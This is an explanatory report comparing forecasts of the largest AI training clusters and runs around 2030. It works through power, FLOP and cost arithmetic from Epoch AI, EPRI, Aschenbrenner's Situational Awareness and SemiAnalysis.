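# How large will AI training clusters and training runs be in 2030? The main forecasts since 2024 compared

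## What the forecasts measure

Companies train a large AI model in one very long computation called a training run. Tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data centre, perform the run and exchange results as they work. A set of chips connected in this way is called a training cluster. Models have so far improved in a fairly regular way as training runs grew, so the leading companies have built ever larger clusters. Since 2024, several groups have forecast how large the biggest clusters and runs will be around 2030.

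The forecasts for 2030 differ widely. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the research institute Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit energy research body, forecasts that the largest single training run will need 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecasts a 100 GW training cluster. The white paper also forecasts more than 100 GW for 2030, but as the total capacity of all the AI data centres in the world. Aschenbrenner therefore expects a single cluster to need roughly as much power as the white paper expects for the whole industry. Judging which growth forecast is right first requires knowing whether each figure covers one training run, one cluster or all AI data centres.

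### Quantities and objects

Forecasters express size in four ways. The most direct is FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal numbers) that a training run performs. Some forecasts count chips, usually in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Electricity companies care about power, in megawatts or gigawatts, and investors care about cost. Converting any of these measures into another requires an extra assumption.

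A figure of 5 GW might refer to one training run, the cluster that hosts it, or a company's fleet, meaning all the AI chips the company uses for any purpose.

Training runs and clusters are easy to confuse because companies often announce a cluster as the site of a future run, but the run may not use the whole cluster. EPRI notes that, to keep their options open, companies may build more than they need. Amazon's planned 2 GW campus for Anthropic could reportedly support one enormous run, but if a run that large proves unnecessary, Amazon may use the campus for smaller models or for inference (running finished models). A cluster can also span several sites. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in separate metropolitan areas.

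The gap between a single training run and a company's whole fleet is much bigger. OpenAI, whose figures are the best documented, used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It rents nearly all of this capacity. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI uses most of that capacity for work other than training its next flagship model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The share spent on final runs was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax,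 two smaller Chinese companies.

That 10% is a share of a year's spending, but a run lasts less than a year, so it takes a larger share of computing while it lasts. If OpenAI's final runs together occupied four months, they took about 30% of its research computing during that time (this reference's arithmetic). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 capacity roughly evenly between research and serving customers. On those proportions, a company with a 10 GW fleet would give its largest run about 1.5 GW (also this reference's arithmetic). A company willing to leave much less computing for experiments could do a larger run.

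The industry total counts every company's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Chips take time to install, so only about 16 million were in use if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's fleet was 10 to 15% of the chips in use. The largest training run used only a modest part of a fleet, and even the largest fleet was a modest part of the industry total.

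### Two identities

Two short formulas connect the quantities. Epoch AI uses versions of both to fill gaps in its database of AI models, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

power = chips × watts per chip, including overhead

Peak speed is the number of operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet. No large run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. EPRI gives 30–40% as typical, and Epoch AI's database notes give a range of 30–50%. The overhead in the power formula covers the rest of the server, the network and, depending on the source, the cooling.

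Because these are identities, forecasters can disagree only about the values of the factors. If two forecasters expect the same FLOP in 2030 but different power, they must differ on at least one of run length, utilisation, chip efficiency and overhead.

### A worked example: Grok 3

The best public test case is Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. According to EPRI, xAI trained the model for perhaps 120 days on about 100,000 H100s at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with a peak power capacity of around 150 megawatts (MW), and the run used roughly 4×10^26 FLOP.

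An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them could perform 9.89×10^19 operations a second. Over 120 days, or 10.4 million seconds, they would perform 1.03×10^27 operations at full speed. The actual total was 4×10^26, so utilisation was about 39% (own arithmetic; rounding the chip's speed to 10^15 also gives 39%), which is at the upper end of EPRI's typical range. Dividing 150 MW of power by 100,000 chips gives 1.5 kilowatts each, slightly more than twice Nvidia's 700-watt rating for the chip alone.

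The 39% utilisation figure assumes that Grok 3 trained on 100,000 chips for 120 days, but the 120 days are only the gap between two events. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus to 2 September 2024 (EPRI's footnote has 2023, evidently a slip), and the main phase of Grok 3's training ended in early January. The run may have started late or not used all the chips. One reason to suspect this is that 100,000 chips accumulate 288 million chip-hours in 120 days, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, for which xAI scaled training up, took only 246 million. If both that estimate and the FLOP figure are right, Grok 3 used fewer than 246 million chip-hours, and its utilisation was above 45% (own arithmetic). That is still believable, and the discrepancy suggests that such reconstructions are accurate to within some tens of per cent.

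The example also shows that cost can mean the price of the hardware or the price of the time a run spends on it. EPRI cites an estimate of $7 billion for the Memphis cluster. To price a run, Denain and Wu divide its FLOP by the speed that a chip achieves, which gives chip-hours, and multiply by the hourly rent. At the $1.90 to $2.20 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for Grok 4, Grok 3's 288 million chip-hours come to between $550 million and $630 million (own arithmetic), less than a tenth of the estimated price of the cluster. xAI still owned the chips when the run ended. A forecast of a "hundred-billion-dollar" training effort therefore means something very different if the money buys the hardware than if it pays only for time on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the price of hardware at about $38 billion for each gigawatt that reaches the computing equipment, or typically $30 billion for each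 gigawatt of the whole facility.

### Which watts

The distinction between critical IT power and facility power recurs throughout the forecasts. Critical IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers and networking. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses in delivering electricity to the racks. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to critical IT power. EPRI estimates that these additions increase the total by 10–30% over critical IT power for large AI data centres. Epoch AI assumes 20% for the biggest cloud companies and 40% for others. Its figures are for peak load on a hot day, when cooling uses the most power.

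Both of these are capacities. A cluster's average power draw during a run is lower, about three quarters of the peak by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and it determines the electricity bill and the emissions. Most forecasts concern peak capacity, which a company has to build or secure from a utility.

The table applies these ratios to 100,000 H100s. The watts per chip in the first three rows come from EPRI and Epoch AI, and the remaining figures are this report's own calculations.

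| What the figure includes | Watts per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 | 70 MW |
| Whole server | 1,275 | 128 MW |
| Critical IT power | 1,453 | 145 MW |
| Facility power, with 20–40% added | 1,744–2,034 | 174–203 MW |
| Average facility draw during training | 1,308–1,526 | 131–153 MW |

EPRI defines its power figures as peak facility power, but leaving aside average draw, its 150 MW for Colossus is closest to the row for critical IT power. Either the site has unusually little overhead or the publicly reported figure was closer to IT power than EPRI's definition implies. OpenAI's 1.9 GW is similarly ambiguous because OpenAI did not specify which kind of power it meant. Epoch AI gives 90% odds to IT power, partly because the other reading would imply that OpenAI has surprisingly few chips.

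Differences in how power is measured can explain little of a 25-fold gap. On these ratios, confusing IT power with facility power changes a figure by at most 40%, and mistaking average draw for peak changes it by another third. Confusing a single training run with a whole fleet can change it by a factor of five or more.

### Why power grows more slowly than computation

A forecaster who expects runs to become a thousand times larger need not expect them to draw a thousand times the power. Chips deliver more computation per watt with each generation, and a longer run spreads its work over more days. EPRI puts this as a division:

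growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in hardware efficiency)

In its example, each year computation grows fourfold, runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient, so power grows only about 2.3-fold.

Grok 3's training run used 100,000 H100s and 145 MW of IT power. Nvidia's next generation of chips includes the GB200, which Epoch AI rates at 2.53 H100-equivalents for 2,090 watts of IT power. At the same utilisation, about 40,000 GB200s could have completed the run in the same time with 83 MW. If the run had lasted 240 days, 20,000 GB200s and 41 MW would have been enough (own arithmetic). The number of operations is the same in all three cases, so it is hard to tell how much training a given amount of power allows without knowing the date and length of the run.

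Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that over the past decade, more efficient hardware cut the power needed for a given amount of training computation 12-fold, lower-precision number formats cut it 8-fold and longer runs cut it 4-fold. Together these amount to a 384-fold reduction, or about 1.8-fold a year (own arithmetic). Power demand still rose because computation grew faster.

EPRI warns that the terms in this division are not independent, so the division does not establish cause and effect. A company that obtains more efficient chips may well keep its power constant and train a bigger model, so that the gain adds FLOP but saves no electricity. A company that decides not to lengthen its runs may accept less computation instead of building a larger cluster.

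### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

The 8-fold saving from number formats affects the units of computation. A computer can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, using similar power.

The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit speed usually has little effect on counts of H100-equivalents. The unit is a ratio of a chip's speed to an H100's, so a chip that also doubles its speed when it moves from 16 bits to 8 gets the same rating in either format. The rating changes for chips with an unusually strong or weak 8-bit mode. Epoch AI rates all chips by their 8-bit speed, so its counts can differ somewhat from those based on 16-bit speed, the definition used here. The format matters more when converting Epoch AI's counts to FLOP, because the reader must decide whether each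 H100-equivalent represents 10^15 operations a second or twice that.

FLOP totals depend more on number format. Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike in its database of models. If Colossus had trained in 8-bit for the same 120 days, on the same chips and at the same utilisation, the total would have been about 8×10^26 FLOP instead of 4×10^26 (own arithmetic). The resulting model might not have been as good as one trained with 8×10^26 operations in 16-bit. EPRI doubts that developers will get the full benefit of the doubling, because lower precision can make training less effective and utilisation may fall.

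The number formats used in training have also changed since the first forecasts. In August 2025 EPRI said that most recent models had been trained in 16-bit formats and expected this to change soon. In its current method for data centres, Epoch AI already assumes that most of the largest runs use 8-bit numbers. A FLOP forecast for 2030 may therefore differ by up to a factor of two because of the number format alone, so comparing it with Grok 3 requires knowing which format the forecaster assumed.

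## The trillion-dollar cluster in Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is the largest headline figure for 2030. It is also the easiest to reproduce, because nearly all of it follows from one growth rate. He published it in June 2024 in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His table starts with the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and each later cluster is ten times the size of the one before. The last column below, added for this report, shows what each cluster would cost if computing power never got cheaper.

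| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison | Cost at 2022 prices (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes | $500 million |
| about 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes | $5 billion |
| about 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large reactor | $50 billion |
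| about 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state | $500 billion |
| about 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production | $5 trillion |

### One growth rate

Tenfold growth every two years is half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, and compounds to 10,000-fold over eight years. Aschenbrenner takes the rate from Epoch AI's estimates, which he discusses in an earlier chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. According to those estimates, the computation that went into leading models had grown at roughly this rate for about fifteen years.

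Training compute had recently grown faster than Aschenbrenner's forecast assumes. Epoch AI estimated that training took about 4×10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019 and between 8×10^24 and 4×10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023, which is growth of at least 0.8 orders of magnitude a year (own arithmetic). Aschenbrenner treats part of that jump as a one-off, because OpenAI went from a small experiment to filling a whole data centre between GPT-2 and GPT-3. His rate was therefore moderate by the standards of 2024, but the forecast is extreme because he sustains that rate until 2030.

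Aschenbrenner applies the historical trend in FLOP per training run to the size of a cluster, which assumes that runs stay the same length. If runs kept lengthening at the pace Epoch AI found for the past decade, a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would need a cluster only about 3,300 times larger, or 33 million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic).

Aschenbrenner's projection starts from outside estimates of the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, and others put it at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Aschenbrenner assumes an H100 is two to three times as fast, which gives about 10,000 H100-equivalents. He dates the cluster to August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training.

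### The price of a cluster

People often put the cost of GPT-4 at $100 million. Aschenbrenner rejects that figure because it covers only about three months' rent on the chips. He argues that a company cannot rent one of the world's largest clusters for only three months, so somebody has to pay to build it. The developer also needs the chips for trial experiments, failed runs and other models.

He reaches his own $500 million figure in two ways. The first is to rent 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each for two to three years, which costs between $440 million and $660 million (this report's arithmetic from his inputs). The second is to buy 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, for $250 million, and double that to about $500 million, because Nvidia's chips make up about half the cost of a cluster. The other half pays for the building, power, cooling, networking and maintenance staff.

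Either way, an H100-equivalent costs about $50,000, and 100 million of them would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner's figure of $1 trillion therefore requires computing to become five times cheaper. He says a gain of about 35% a year in FLOP per dollar would achieve this, but a fivefold gain over the eight years from 2022 requires only 22% a year. At 35% a year, the gain would be 11-fold and the cluster would cost about $450 billion. His figures fit better if the gains start in 2024, when he was writing, since six years at 35% would bring the cost down to about $830 billion (all own arithmetic).

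His own evidence fits the lower rate better. He expects Nvidia's then-forthcoming B100 to deliver about 1.5 times the H100's FLOP per dollar, and calls the B100 unusually cheap. He sees little gain from the A100 to the H100, or at most 1.5-fold if one counts the H100's 8-bit mode. That step took two years, so even a 1.5-fold gain is only 22% a year. He also reads Epoch AI's data as showing less than a tenfold gain over a decade, which is under 26% a year, and expects progress to slow. The 35% looks optimistic, and it is unnecessary for the table, since the clusters for 2024, 2026 and 2028 fit his cost ranges with no gain at all, as the last column shows.

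### One kilowatt per chip

Aschenbrenner cites SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 1,400 watts per H100, including cooling, networking and storage. His table assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, to allow for some improvement in efficiency. He uses the same value for every year from 2022 to 2030, so the power figures are proportional to the chip counts. Running at full power all year, the 2030 cluster would use 876 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with the roughly 4,250 terawatt-hours the United States produces annually.

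Assuming a constant kilowatt per H100-equivalent ignores later gains in hardware efficiency. Nvidia's GB200 already needs only about 0.83 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. Aschenbrenner himself mentions a rumoured cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100-equivalents on 1 GW, or 0.71 kilowatts each (own arithmetic).

Situational Awareness addresses the objection that more efficient chips will reduce the power clusters need. Much of the past gain in efficiency came from designing chips specifically for AI and using less precise numbers. Once designers have exhausted both, Situational Awareness expects only slow improvements from chip manufacturing. Cooling, networking and storage also use about half the power, and they will still need electricity even if chips improve. If an unexpected breakthrough did make chips much more efficient, Situational Awareness expects that companies would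 use the same power to perform more computation.

That last reply is a reasonable guess about how companies will behave, and EPRI makes a similar point. But the reply changes the basis of the forecast. Aschenbrenner started with a trend in computation and calculated the power it would require. If companies use as much power as they can afford, the amount depends on their budget and the price of a gigawatt, and the trend in computation no longer determines it.

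One problem with the table is that the cost per gigawatt falls from $50 billion for the 2022 cluster to $10 billion for the 2030 cluster (own arithmetic). This happens because Aschenbrenner assumes that computing will get cheaper but not more energy-efficient. He gives no reason for a gigawatt to become so much cheaper, and he even expects construction to cost more because companies will have to build new power plants rather than buy electricity from existing ones.

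Later prices suggest no such fall. Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power covers only the hardware. Stargate, the data-centre programme OpenAI and several partners announced in 2025, is to provide 10 GW for $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At these prices, $1 trillion buys between 20 and 33 GW, and 100 GW costs $3 trillion to $5 trillion (own arithmetic). Either the $1 trillion or the 100 GW could be defended separately, but the two are hard to reconcile for the same cluster.

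### Gas, turbines and chip factories

Aschenbrenner thinks power is probably the biggest constraint on supply. US electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and a large new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He proposes using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate just under 150 GW with ordinary generators or 250 GW with more efficient combined-cycle plants.

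He estimates that the 2030 cluster would need about 1,200 new wells. A rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs, the number then working in the Marcellus, could finish in ten months. The estimate seems somewhat low. He assumes that a new well yields about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, and at his conversion rates 100 GW would take about 1,400 wells with combined-cycle plants and 2,400 with ordinary generators (own arithmetic). Forty rigs could still drill those in one to two years, so the error barely weakens his argument.

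He admits that the generators are the harder part. At a little under $1,000 per kilowatt, 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the price he gives for the cluster. He thought builders could complete a combined-cycle plant in about two years, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that waiting times for large gas turbines had reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. With a six-year wait, a turbine ordered in mid-2026 would arrive in 2032.

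Aschenbrenner blames the remaining obstacles on policy, namely slow permits and the climate commitments of government and the technology companies. He notes in a footnote that the problem would be much easier if developers could spread a training run over 100 locations, because no single place would have to supply the whole 100 GW.

Aschenbrenner is less worried about the supply of chips. In 2024 AI chips took up less than about 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them. He estimates that TSMC could make about 400,000 advanced wafers a month, counting an older generation, and that each wafer yields about 35 H100s. At those rates, 100 million chips would take about 60% of a year's output, or about 95% without the older generation (this report's calculation). He concludes that roughly one year of TSMC's whole production could supply the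 trillion-dollar cluster.

TSMC could not give all its output to one customer, and other AI companies would want chips too. Aschenbrenner therefore expects TSMC to need dozens of new factories at around $20 billion each. With memory and packaging, the total cost could exceed $1 trillion. In the short run, he thinks packaging and high-bandwidth memory are the tighter limits.

### Who would pay for it

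Aschenbrenner expects total investment in AI to double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The largest cluster grows faster, at 3.2-fold a year, so it rises from the equivalent of 1–2% of the world's annual chip shipments in 2024 to about 10% in 2028. He explains the increase by expecting the industry to consolidate into a few leading laboratories. The two growth rates cannot continue together for long, because by about 2033 a single cluster would hold as many chips as the whole world makes in a year (own arithmetic).

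To estimate demand, Aschenbrenner extrapolates from OpenAI's revenue, which reportedly doubled from $1 billion a year to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. If revenue kept doubling every six months, a large company would reach about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Microsoft, for example, could earn that much if a third of Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on. For revenue beyond that, he relies on AI doing the work of office employees, whose wages total tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide. If revenue fell short, he thinks governments might pay for national security reasons.

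He also cites historical precedents. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at 0.4% of US economic output. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. British railway investment in the 1840s totalled about 40% of a year's output over a decade, an average of 4% a year. These cases give good support to his forecast of $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of US output, but much less to the $8 trillion he expects in 2030. That would be about 24% of US output in one year (own arithmetic), although companies and governments in other countries would pay some of it. Of his examples, only China's total investment across its economy and government borrowing in the world wars are on that scale.

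### How firmly he held it

Aschenbrenner calls both his tables rough back-of-the-envelope calculations. He says that $1 trillion might well buy half an order of magnitude more computation than the table gives for 2030, which would be about 320 million H100-equivalents. He is also less confident about larger clusters. In the first chapter of Situational Awareness, he calls a cluster 100 times the size of GPT-4's "very likely" by the end of 2027, a year later than in his table, and one nearly 1,000 times as large only plausible by then. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the day the essays came out, he said the trillion-dollar cluster would take "a bit more acceleration", although in the table it requires only that the existing trend continue.

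Aschenbrenner's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027 does not depend on the 100 GW cluster in the last line of the table. By AGI he means AI able to do the work of an AI researcher, and he thinks it will probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less. He told Patel that his best guess was around 10 GW, at a cost of a couple of hundred billion dollars. The trillion-dollar cluster is for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or for AGI if it proves harder than he expects.

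### Later verdicts

xAI's Colossus matched the essay's 2024 figures for chips and cost three months after the essay appeared, though it needed about 50% more power. Three months is too short for this to count as much of a forecast, but it does confirm that the table's starting point and first step were about right.

Reviewers have since judged the forecast favourably, but mostly on evidence that is not about individual training clusters. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), the report of a reading group that worked through the essays, finds progress towards the trillion-dollar cluster on schedule because Stargate was going ahead. It expresses doubt about how far construction had got and asks readers for corrections. Stargate is a building programme for OpenAI's computing in general, so its 10 GW does not establish the size of any one training cluster.

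*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which its author wrote with substantial help from an AI model, concludes that investment has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections and that training compute is on track. AI revenue is behind. The scorecard's highest estimate is about $60 billion a year in March 2026, while Aschenbrenner projected $100 billion by the middle of the year.

The other retrospectives also focus on spending and energy. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt, who says Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027. Dubach finds support for the claims that power would limit the American build-up and that companies would turn to gas despite their climate pledges. Meta, for instance, ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5 GW site in Louisiana. Dubach also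 notes that Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund whose investments benefit if people believe the essay.

These findings so far support the total-investment forecast. They are weaker evidence for the cluster forecast, because the industry could spend as much as Aschenbrenner predicted but spread it across many clusters, most of them used to serve customers.

Aschenbrenner has become more confident. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told investors in his fund on 24 November 2026 to expect superintelligence in 2028. The same letter disclosed a 65% loss for the third quarter. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports that he now expects the leading laboratories' combined revenue to exceed $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

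He also expects computing to stay so scarce that by 2029 its market price could reach $26 per kilowatt-hour of electricity used, while the market expects $1.66. A gigawatt running all year would earn about $230 billion at $26, several times what it costs to build, and about $15 billion at $1.66 (own arithmetic). The case for a 100 GW cluster is therefore far stronger at the higher price. As for supply, 晓静 reports that he expects that from 2028 AI will help design chips and build chip factories, and robots will do more and more of the data centre construction.

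## SemiAnalysis's count of data-centre capacity

Aschenbrenner started from a trend in computation and then asked whether anyone could build the clusters it implied. SemiAnalysis, the firm whose estimate of power per chip he used, instead adds up the capacity of individual data centres, finished and unfinished, and compares the sum with the power that future shipments of AI chips will need. Its forecast of 80 GW for AI covers training, experiments and inference at every company in the world, so it is not directly comparable with Aschenbrenner's 100 GW for one cluster. Industry-wide capacity still matters for the largest training runs, because they can only use data centres that have been built.

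### Counting sites

The method dates from March 2024, when *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) combined two databases. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) The first listed more than 3,500 data centres in North America, with estimated completion dates for those under construction. The second was SemiAnalysis's forecast of shipments of each AI chip. For other continents, SemiAnalysis used regional totals from the market research firm Structure Research. It also tracked some notable projects by satellite, such as up to 1,000 MW that mainly Chinese companies were developing in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

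The buildings give an estimate of how much power could be available to AI chips, and the shipments give an estimate of how much the chips will need. If they need more than is available, some owners will have chips they can't power.

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* has since grown to cover more than 6,000 facilities and over 200 companies, with figures from 2017 to 2032. The firm's analysts follow each site from bare land to working servers. Property records and permits show that a developer is assembling land. Satellite images show the foundations and steel, and later the cooling plant and backup generators, whose size indicates how much power the building can handle. Utility filings and freedom-of-information requests show when electricity reaches the site.

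One example is a data centre in New Jersey that the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. In September 2025 a DataOne executive said that delivery was imminent. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) compares that statement with a satellite image from 15 December. The chillers for the second half of the first 50 MW building were still not in place, so the site could cool at most about 25 MW of equipment, compared with the 100 MW that DataOne had promised by the end of the year.

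Most announced projects never get that far, so the forecast depends heavily on which ones the analysts believe. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined source of power, and approved permits. They move weaker projects to 2028 or later, or leave them out. Developers have asked US grids to connect more than 1,000 GW of new load. In Texas alone, requests came to more than 410 GW in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis dismisses 311 GW of Texan data-centre demand as phantom.

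SemiAnalysis also has less evidence from sites for later years. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros said that SemiAnalysis uses satellite images mainly to forecast six quarters ahead, in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). The site of a data centre that will open in 2030 may be an empty field today. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2030 must therefore depend much more than its figures for next year on expected demand for chips and on judgements about early projects.

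### From chips to megawatts

Patel and colleagues convert chip shipments into power demand by estimating how much power each type of chip and the equipment around it need. Their example is a cluster of 20,480 H100s in Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per chip | 10,200 W ÷ 8 | 1,275 W |
| With storage, management servers and network switches | 11,112 W ÷ 8 | 1,389 W |
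| Critical IT power | 20,480 × 1,389 W | 28.4 MW |
| Average IT draw (own arithmetic) | 28.4 MW × 80% | 22.8 MW |
| Average draw from the grid | 22.8 MW × 1.25 | 28–29 MW |
| Electricity in a year | average draw × 8,760 hours | about 249,000 MWh |
| Annual bill | at $0.083 per kWh | $20.7 million |

The 80% is the share of its rated power that the equipment draws on average. It does not measure how much of a chip's arithmetic speed is used, since a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. The 1.25 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which accounts for cooling and electrical losses.

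The average draw from the grid equals the critical IT power only because 0.8 times 1.25 is 1. The site needs a larger connection, because the facility would draw 35.6 MW, or about 1,740 watts per chip (own arithmetic), if all the equipment ran at its rated power at once. In his table, Aschenbrenner took SemiAnalysis's 1,400 watts per H100 to include cooling. That is right for average consumption but about 20% too low for the capacity that a utility has to provide.

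The 1,389 watts is within 5% of Epoch AI's figure for critical IT power, and Patel and colleagues say that Nvidia's standard design includes somewhat more storage and other equipment than many buyers install. Errors in this figure are unlikely to change an industry forecast much. The number of chips is far less certain. In early 2024 stock analysts expected Nvidia to ship more than 3 million that year, which would need over 4.2 GW, but Patel and colleagues thought that estimate was badly wrong.

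### The 2024 forecast

Patel and colleagues added up all the chips and forecast that the world's data centres would need 96 GW of critical IT power in 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023. AI would account for about 40 GW, enough to power about 29 million H100s at 1,389 watts each (this report's calculation). Capacity had been growing by 12–15% a year, and they expected annual growth to rise to 25%.

Patel and colleagues' forecast was high at the time, though not the highest. The International Energy Agency had just published an estimate equivalent to about 10 GW for AI in 2026, a quarter of their figure and a level they expected AI to pass by early 2025. Others were still repeating an old worst case in which data centres would use 24% of the world's electricity by 2030, while Patel and colleagues expected 4.5%.

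SemiAnalysis's figures are slightly inconsistent. It attributes 90% of the growth from 49 to 96 GW to AI, which comes to about 42 GW, more than the 40 GW it gives as AI's entire share in 2026 (own arithmetic). Since AI already used several gigawatts in 2023, it probably accounts for closer to 80% of the growth. The 40 GW is therefore best read as a round number.

More importantly, Patel and colleagues derived the 96 GW "purely from chip demand", so it is the power the chips would need if every buyer found data-centre space for them. They warned that construction would be less smooth and expected a power shortage, particularly in the United States, where data-centre capacity would have to triple between 2023 and 2027.

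Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), which uses the same forecast to support the company's own projections, reports that SemiAnalysis expects roughly 80 GW of critical IT power for AI in 2028, with 56 GW of it in the United States. AI capacity would therefore double between 2026 and 2028, growing about 41% a year, whereas Aschenbrenner projects that the largest cluster will grow 3.2-fold a year.

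### Additions up to 2030

SemiAnalysis has since raised its forecast. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect the United States to add 21 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. They write "+21GW" and "+84GW" without stating that these are yearly additions, but the rest of the article makes little sense otherwise. For instance, they predict that data centres will buy more than 50 GW of on-site generating equipment a year by 2029. If additions grow by the same percentage each year, they total about 236 GW over the five years (own arithmetic). That includes data centres used for work other than AI, though AI accounts for most of the growth.

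The American grid cannot supply this much. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count only the power-plant capacity that grid operators can rely on when demand peaks, which for a solar farm is far below its rated capacity. On that basis, the United States adds about 15 GW a year, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade, and factories and homes need some of it. They calculate that spare capacity is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

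Developers are therefore building their own power stations next to their data centres, which the industry calls "behind the meter" generation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. The title of their article suggests a total above 40 GW by that year, but with a question mark.

SemiAnalysis tracks individual orders for on-site generators in its *Energy Model*. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that it had counted 75 GW of binding orders for AI data centres by September 2026, about 20 GW of which buyers had placed in the second quarter alone. Very little of that capacity is running, and Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of US IT capacity by the end of 2026. Reaching 40 GW by the end of 2028 would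 require growth of about 3.7-fold a year.

The orders are large enough for that. A gigawatt of servers needs more than a gigawatt of generators, because some generators are always out of service and cooling also uses power. At a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, OpenAI will run 1.4 GW of IT equipment on more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or about 1.5 watts of generation per watt of IT equipment. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators could support about 49 GW of servers (own arithmetic).

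Gas turbines looked like the main obstacle to Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster, and Dubach found a six-year wait for large ones. SemiAnalysis puts the wait at three to four years and finds that developers have avoided it by buying piston engines and fuel cells. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. Off-grid power plants are often less efficient, but AI companies can afford them. A plant for 1 GW of servers costs about $5 billion, and Holbrook and colleagues think the same gigawatt can earn up to $100 billion a year from inference. A tenth of that revenue would cover the plant's cost in six months (own arithmetic).

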